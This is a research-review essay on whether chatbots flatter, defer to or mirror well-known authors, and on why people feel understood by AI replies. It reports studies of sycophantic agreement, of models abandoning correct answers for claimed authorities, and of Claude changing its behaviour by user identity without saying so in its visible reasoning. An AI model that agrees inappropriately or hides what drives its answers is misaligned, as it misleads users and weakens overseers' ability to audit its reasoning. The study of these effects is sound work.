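For three of the models, a paragraph or so of notes had a much larger effect on agreement than the conversations they summarized. The notes came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may account for part of the difference. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. This kind of agreement seems to come from having any conversation history, so it would affect Dawkins and a retired biology teacher alike.

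*OP-Bench* (2026) similarly found that models used more words of agreement and deference when they could draw on stored memories, whatever the user's background and interests. The instructions also told the models to act as the user's friend, which may have encouraged this wording.

Jain and colleagues got a different result for viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. Forty-five percent of the students judged Claude's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate,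 compared with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

This is the most useful result so far for the hypothesis because mirroring, unlike flattery, required knowing the person. A model that recognized Anna might therefore mirror her from the first message, using what it learned about her opinions in training. The study can't show that this happens. Students whose politics were easy to infer had probably talked about politics more, which may have affected the explanations in other ways.

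Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a model's agreement depends on whose profile it sees. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else changed it very little. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

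This seems to conflict with the students' results, where understanding the person didn't affect flattery, but the messages may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues used conflicts that any student might have had, so a profile added little. The fictional users wrote about things that fit their lives, so a profile could make their claims sound better informed. If so, a model that correctly recognized Anna might give her arguments about housing more weight, and one that mistook her for another columnist might not. However, even the right profile's effect shrank to 2.4 points above the baseline when a long stretch of science and math questions separated it from the message. Information a model learned in pretraining isn't in the conversation at all, so we can't assume it has the same effect as a profile.

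Personal details also affect a model's replies differently depending on what the user wants from it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models profiles of invented users and had another model compare their replies with ones written without a profile. The profiles generally made replies more emotionally supportive and more hedged. But when users asked for personal advice, the profiles also made the models more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem. In debates, the profiles made the models more open to the user's position. The researchers ran ten-round debates with a single model, which abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience.

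An author who asks for feedback may therefore benefit from being recognized. A model that knows a novelist's earlier books could point out that the new one ends the same way as one of them. But the same novelist might find the model easier to win over in an argument about consciousness.

Most of these experiments gave a model an invented or simplified history. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a design closer to ordinary use. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions about the election in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges scored the answers for partisan slant. Asking twice in each setting shows how much the answers vary by chance. A public figure could use this design to rule out stored notes as the explanation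 for a model's agreement, since turning memory off removes those notes but leaves whatever the model learned about them in training.

### Deference to experts

A model might also agree with a recognized author because it treats them as an authority. One forum post is titled *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*. A commenter replied that some of this is reasonable, since a coding assistant should back down more readily for a good programmer than for a beginner. According to another comment, the model in the study didn't try to find out whether the user might know the answer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that defers to Dawkins on natural selection may be weighing the evidence sensibly. It would have less justification for deferring to him on whether Claude is conscious, where a career in biology counts for less.

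Some evidence suggests that models treat an authority differently from a user. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note began "According to the verified source, the answer is", seven models gave up 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. For most of the models, a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer had less effect. Neither affected Gemini 3.1 Pro.

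Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two tendencies inside three open models. They averaged a model's internal activity with and without the note, and took the difference as the pattern associated with the source. They found the pattern for the user in the same way. Finally they removed each pattern and measured how much agreement with the wrong answer changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Pattern removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
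|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user pattern barely changed agreement with the source in any of the three models, so training a model not to defer to its users could leave its deference to sources largely in place. But in OLMo 3.1, removing the source pattern affected agreement with the user about as much as removing the user pattern did.

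A famous author can be both a user and a cited source. If Anna tells a model that rent control reduces building, the model may already know her name from articles that cite her as an authority on the subject. It might then treat her opinion more like a verified source than like a user's opinion. This is speculation, since the notes named no real person and the questions were about facts. Researchers could test it by attributing the same claim to an anonymous user, to Anna as the user, and to Anna as a quoted expert.

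### Giving the model a famous name

The 280 identities that Zhong and colleagues used, as described earlier, were well-known AI people, their invented colleagues, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. In the main experiment, Claude received an e-mail address and a short memory file with the user's name and workplace or profession. Every identity then sent exactly the same messages, about 100 for each task:

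- Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the list, and said how confident it was that it would really act that way.
- It estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions.
- It graded an AI assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
- It answered requests that sounded risky but could have had an innocent purpose.

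Compared with the average for ordinary Americans, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known AI people, and its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower. It also graded replies slightly more harshly. The invented colleagues had smaller effects in the same direction, so the difference came partly from the employer and partly from the name.

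Celebrities outside AI barely affected Claude's confidence, which differed from the baseline by only 0.24 points in a version of the dilemma task without reasoning. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a model agrees more with anyone who appears often in its training data, because Claude could list the achievements of many of these actors and athletes. Something more specific about the AI people must have mattered, such as what was written about their work in the training data.

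Differences between individuals were larger than differences between groups. Claude's confidence in its choices fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, far outside the range for ordinary users, and it was much more likely to reason before answering. On the risky-sounding requests, it reasoned 19% of the time for ordinary users and 51% of the time for Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The five identities with the largest total effect were all safety researchers, a group that made up only 23 of the 280 identities.

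Claude was less suspicious of Askell and more suspicious of Emily Bender, and these results look most like favor and disfavor. It also gave Askell a full answer 8.1 points more often than average, and Bender 13 points less often. Claude may associate Askell with Anthropic and Bender with sharp criticism of language models, though neither woman's published opinions were relevant to the requests. Bender has written a great deal about language models, so her case also shows that being prominent in the training data can make a model less accommodating.

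The result for Bender is better supported than the one for Askell. With 100 requests per identity, chance alone moves a suspicion rate by about 2.8 points in either direction, so a 14-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Askell's average combines two e-mail addresses with very different results. Suspicion fell by 11 points with an address she has published, but by only 3.3 points with one the researchers made up from her name and employer, a drop close to what chance would produce. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized published addresses from their training data. If so, the published address would have identified her more clearly.

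### Other models and hidden effects

Some of these effects also appear in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with invented Anthropic employees and ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With Askell, 22 models expressed lower confidence than with ordinary users, and 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the replies. About half to two thirds of these drops were statistically significant, and no model showed a significant increase.

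Which people have the largest effect depends on the model. When the researchers repeated most of the experiment with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell fell to 45th place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written online about the dangers of AI for decades, came first. He fits the description of an overrepresented author very well, but his rank is only weak support for the hypothesis. Second place went to "Angel Diaz", an invented employee of the safety organization Redwood Research, about whom no model could have learned anything from the training data. Apparently, an employer's name or chance can have as large an effect as real fame.

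A user would struggle to notice any of this. Claude's visible reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of the trials the researchers checked. Older models mentioned this more often. In the comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning, and the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the effect on confidence was still about 80% as large. So an author can't conclude that their name made no difference just because a chatbot's reasoning doesn't mention it.

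### Whether harsher grades can be a way to please

Claude's harsher grading could still be a form of flattery. The replies it graded were supposedly its own, and people who study the faults of language models may well prefer a model that judges itself severely. If Claude has learned this, it could be grading itself harshly to please them.

Some details fit this reading. The gap between famous AI people and others narrowed when the researchers told Claude that the replies came from GPT or an unnamed AI model. It also narrowed when they asked for objective grades and told Claude not to be sycophantic. Neither change closed the gap, so something else was probably involved. Three of four long, detailed sets of grading instructions did close it, perhaps because they left Claude less room for judgment.

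A user's stated job could have a similar effect even if the user wasn't famous. When an invented Anthropic employee's profile described work on testing Claude for misbehavior, Claude's confidence in its choices fell by 3.8 points, more than for the average well-known AI person. Most of this effect disappeared when Claude answered without reasoning, while the effect of famous names mostly remained. Claude apparently reached the two results in partly different ways, one of which involved reasoning about the user's job.

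These changes are also very small. An author wouldn't feel understood or misunderstood because a grade was 7.0 instead of 7.1. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured answers to single questions with fixed wording, and they say longer conversations might give a model more chances to adapt to its user.

### The test that is still missing

Zhong and colleagues identified users by name or e-mail address, so they didn't test whether a model would behave differently after recognizing someone's prose. Their tasks also didn't involve a user's own opinions or drafts. The study shows that a famous name can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the model agrees more with that person.

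Running the opposite-view test under two names would show whether a model favors a well-known author or the opinions it associates with her. Suppose researchers submit equally good columns for and against rent control, once under Anna's name and once under the name of an invented columnist at the same newspaper. Under the invented name, the model endorses 60% of the columns against rent control and 50% of those for it. If it endorses 75% and 65% under Anna's name, it favors a famous columnist whatever she argues. If it endorses 75% and 35%, it favors the opinions it associates with her. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with the names removed and the columns in Anna's own prose, because authors would least expect the model to recognize them then.

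Anna has never argued for rent control, so a model that knows her work might respond to such a column by asking what changed her mind. This would lower the model's rate of endorsement, but it would also be unusually clear evidence that the model had connected her name with her views.

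## When a reply makes a person feel understood

Even if a model agreed with Anna because it had recognized her, she might not feel understood. She might find the agreement glib, or fail to notice it. Testing this requires experiments with people, and researchers have mostly studied replies to personal troubles, such as losing a job, and seldom replies to opinions or drafts.

### AI replies and the AI label

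The best-known experiment is now dated, since it used Microsoft's Bing Chat. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a complicated situation in their own lives. Each person then received a written reply, either from Bing Chat or from another participant who had instructions to make them feel understood. The researchers also told each person that the reply came from a human or from Bing Chat, and varied this label independently of who had actually written the reply.

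A Korean course page on statistics, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reruns the analysis on the public data from 455 people. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | AI reply | Human reply | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| The responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| The reply was accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
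| Connection to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

A reply from Bing Chat raised the sense of being heard by 0.57 points, and an AI label lowered it by 0.68. The two effects added up, so an accurately labeled AI reply should score only about 0.1 points below an accurately labeled reply from a stranger who was trying to be nice. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* confirms that people with accurate labels felt equally heard by both. Someone using a chatbot normally knows what it is, so this is the most relevant comparison for Dawkins.

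The label also changed how accurate people thought the reply was, although the label was unrelated to what the reply said. Accuracy ratings therefore depend partly on who people think wrote the reply.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found the same pattern in answers to medical questions. People rated a chatbot's answers as more empathetic than physicians' answers, but rated any answer higher if they believed a physician had written it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that these effects are compatible, because one is a judgment about the reply and the other about its source.

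In a later paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful events and choose a truthfully labelled reply from either a human or ChatGPT. In the first three studies, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet in the second study, ChatGPT's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale.

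Much of that lead came from the weakness of the human replies, which undergraduate research assistants had written. The lead shrank to 0.21 points against a set of highly rated human replies, some by trained crisis responders. People also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, so those who disliked the idea of AI sympathy contributed fewer ratings of it.

People felt much more heard when a reply seemed to have taken effort, and they thought ChatGPT had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. This could affect novelists strongly. A friend would need days to read a manuscript and write three detailed pages about it, so an author may respond to three such pages from a chatbot as if they showed devotion, even though the chatbot produced them in seconds.

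Several days of conversation may strengthen the impression of being understood. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people rated the empathy of technology at 67.8 after five days of friendly chats with an AI, compared with 51.6 after a period of journaling. Their trust in chatbots did not change.

### Feeling understood and being understood

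The scales in these experiments measure approval as well as understanding. Yin and colleagues measured feeling heard with six items on whether the reply made people feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Wenger and colleagues combined three items on feeling comforted, cared for and validated. A kind reply could score well on all three even if the responder had misread the situation. Yin and colleagues separately asked recipients whether the responder had understood them and got much the same result, but those answers are still the recipients' impressions.

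Wenger and colleagues didn't compare the impression with any measure of accuracy. Yin and colleagues did. They had people rate how strongly they felt six emotions, such as fear and anger, and had the responders guess those ratings. If $r_k$ is the person's rating of emotion $k$ and $g_k$ is the guess, the error is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} |g_k - r_k|.$$

Bing Chat guessed well in general, according to cjleelab. For the first person in the data, its guesses were off by an average of 0.83 points on the seven-point scale. But this is an easy test of understanding, because guessing that someone who has just lost a job is sad and worried takes no knowledge of that particular person.

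In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared how understood people felt with how accurately a system judged their feelings. Over two weeks of everyday use, nineteen people told the system, which was built on Claude Opus 4.8, about events in their lives in 1,093 sessions. Each time, the system estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the person's feelings were on a nine-point scale, and it was off by 1.2 points on average. People rated its understanding at 5.45 out of 7, and this rating was almost unrelated to the size of the error.

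This suggests that people's impressions came from something other than an accurate first guess. Fourteen of the 19 said they valued the system's clarifications and follow-up questions. Their impressions may still have been correct, since they never saw the estimates and a conversation can recover from a bad first guess.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of every three answers contained a planted mistake that broke a requirement.

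| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the higher rating was deserved, because the assistant did follow the preferences people had given. But they felt better understood by an assistant that broke their stated requirements just as often. They also accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on a subject it had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. A novelist whose chatbot asks a good question about the narrator may therefore check its remarks about the narrator less carefully.

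### Agreement without compliments

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how people react to praise and to agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview. Half of them then adopted the user's opinion and argued for it, while the others kept presenting both sides. Within each half, one version gave compliments and the other had a neutral, professional tone. Afterward, people rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7:

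| Tone | Moved toward the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also gave compliments, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. Twenty-six people who had talked to the chatbot that both complimented and agreed with them expressed skepticism about it, and one compared it to a yes-man. A participant whose neutral chatbot had changed its position to agree with him doubted that it was programmed to do so, explaining, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

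These are fairly small differences from one short conversation on one subject. People rated the complimentary versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81). *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), a summary from the College of Journalism and Communications at Sun's university, UF, reports that the shifts in opinion were much less noticeable without compliments. The paper supports a slightly narrower claim, that people noticed the shifts on average and that those who got a neutral tone found them more authentic. It doesn't report how many people noticed them in each tone.

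The result matters for writers who think they are immune to compliments. Suppose a columnist who has ignored flattery for decades shows his draft to a chatbot. If it calls the draft brilliant, he discounts everything it says next. Another chatbot defends rent control in a dry tone, considers his objections and concedes them one at a time. He is watching for praise and sees none, so he has no reason to be on guard and will probably conclude that he won the argument.

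He may have won the argument, since a good one should change a reader's mind. The opposite-view test would help him find out. If the model had also learned his columns in training, its concessions might use his best arguments and look especially thoughtful, though no experiment has tested this.

Sun and Wang didn't measure whether their chatbots understood people's reasons. Two coders checked 50 chats to see whether the chatbot had correctly identified the user's stated position, but Sun and Wang report how often the coders agreed with each other, not how often the chatbot was right.

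### Trust and certainty

Agreement also affects what people believe about themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight turns, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people with the disapproving one, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies as better, and were more inclined to use it again.

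In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues showed people the same replies to an imagined conflict, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. People trusted the supposed AI less, but endorsement made them about as certain of being right with either label. A warm tone had no significant effect on their certainty either. But endorsement raised their belief in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm, which fits Sun and Wang's finding that compliments make agreement look insincere.

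A person can distrust a flatterer and still end up more convinced. People who saw the adviser as objective were also influenced more, and participants often described the chatbots that endorsed them as objective, fair or honest.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement raising people's certainty and how much from disapproval lowering it. The effect may also be smaller for a columnist's opinions than for quarrels. A person may be unsure who was at fault in a quarrel, but Anna has argued against rent control for years and is probably close to certain already. In Sun and Wang's study, people who started with the most extreme opinions changed them least. Agreement could still make her trust the chatbot more and be more willing to accept what it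 says about other subjects.

Older psychology research suggests three reasons a reply might feel more personal than it is. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on famous authors using chatbots, so applying them to authors is speculative.

### Vague remarks that seem personal

In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a written description of their personality. On average, the students rated how well the descriptions fit them at about 4.3 out of 5. Forer had given everyone the same description, much of it from an astrology book. One line was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's tendency to accept a description as personal even though it would fit almost anyone.

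Some of Bing Chat's success may have come from such remarks. It used the phrase "that sounds like a very" in eight of ten replies that cjleelab prints in full, and told the person what they deserve in seven. Most of the ten also include details of the person's situation, so they are not purely generic. A literary equivalent would be telling a comic novelist that there is grief beneath the humor, which is true of many comic novels.

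People accept vague descriptions of themselves more readily if they think someone wrote the descriptions specifically for them. The psychologist C. R. Snyder found in 1974 that people rated a horoscope as more accurate when they believed it was based on their exact date of birth. An author who has just pasted in 90,000 words has a much better reason to think the reply is about him. If the model has learned about his earlier books in training, it can also attach a vague remark to a true fact, for example by saying that the new novel "returns to the loneliness" of his first one. It couldn't do this for an unknown writer who hadn't supplied the facts.

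On the other hand, a prominent author has read hundreds of reviews and knows the stock phrases. He can also ask which chapter a remark refers to and judge the answer, because he knows the book well. Guinzburg had written the essays that ChatGPT was discussing, so she caught it inventing their contents, but a stranger reading the same conversation might have been impressed.

### Liking people who agree

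The psychologist Donn Byrne published a study in 1961 that used a similar deception. He collected students' opinions on 26 subjects, and later showed them answers that supposedly came from another student. He had made up the answers so that the stranger agreed with some students about everything and with others about nothing. Students liked the agreeing stranger far more, and also judged them more intelligent and better informed. In 1965 Byrne and Don Nelson found that liking depended on the proportion of opinions in common, and that the number made little difference.

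If a chatbot identified Anna and brought up a doubt about public schools that she had expressed only in print, she might take this for real agreement. She would be less likely to suspect flattery, because she hadn't mentioned schools to the chatbot. This is the strongest reason to expect that similarity affects overrepresented authors more than others.

But agreement is nothing special for a columnist with 100,000 readers, many of whom write to say that they feel exactly as she does. She may value a well-informed opponent more. She also knows that her opinions are public, so if the chatbot's view on vouchers unexpectedly matched hers, she might ask whether her columns were in its training data.

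In 2008 Matthew Montoya and others reviewed 313 studies and found that people's liking for each other in established relationships was related to how similar they thought they were, but not to how similar they actually were. If people respond to chatbots the same way, an author who has talked to one for weeks could feel a strong affinity for it because they agreed on a few things early on.

### Familiar wording

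People tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed this in 1999 with claims such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read claims true slightly more often. Repetition has a similar effect, perhaps because it makes reading easier. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that plausible statements seemed more valid to people who had seen them in earlier sessions.

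Authors have read their own phrases and arguments more often than anyone else has. When a model that has learned Dawkins's writing explains natural selection from the point of view of the gene, he should find the explanation exceptionally easy to follow. He could mistakenly conclude from this ease that the model has a clear mind like his own. Expertise may not do much to prevent this mistake, since Lisa Fazio and others found in 2015 that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the correct answer.

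An author who notices the borrowing may react differently. In 1992 Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino found that repetition made pictures more likable mainly when they flashed by too quickly for people to recognize. Perhaps people discount familiarity when they know where it comes from. That would fit the reactions of authors such as Alexander, who saw his own habits in an imitation and hated it. If so, a model would be more likely to make an author feel understood by using his reasoning in fresh words than by using his catchphrases.

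Chatbots also write clear, conventional prose that nearly everyone finds easy to read. Comparing how an author and a stranger respond to the same reply would show how much of that ease is specific to the author. Professional writers might enjoy conventional prose less than others do, given how much the trained writers in the imitation experiments disliked clichés.

### Experiments with well-known authors

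None of the chatbot experiments above recruited well-known authors, and nobody seems to have published one that did. Most participants came from paid online panels and student pools. Quan and colleagues recruited through university and social media channels, and their participants were 25 years old on average. People like these don't have decades of public writing for a model to draw on, so their answers can't show whether having it makes a person easier or harder to impress.

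An experiment on the Barnum effect would be a practical start. Suppose 40 well-known novelists each submit an unpublished draft. A chatbot assesses every draft, and the researchers remove titles, names and plot details from the assessments. Each novelist then reads two assessments in random order, believing that both are about their own draft, though one is about another novelist's draft in the same genre. They rate how much understanding of their book each assessment shows.

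If the novelists rate assessments of their own drafts 5.6 out of 7 on average and assessments of other people's drafts 5.4, they are responding almost entirely to remarks that would suit any similar book. If the averages are 5.6 and 3.0, even the general remarks contain something specific to the draft. Repeating the experiment with 40 unknown novelists would show whether well-known ones are more easily fooled by an assessment of someone else's work.
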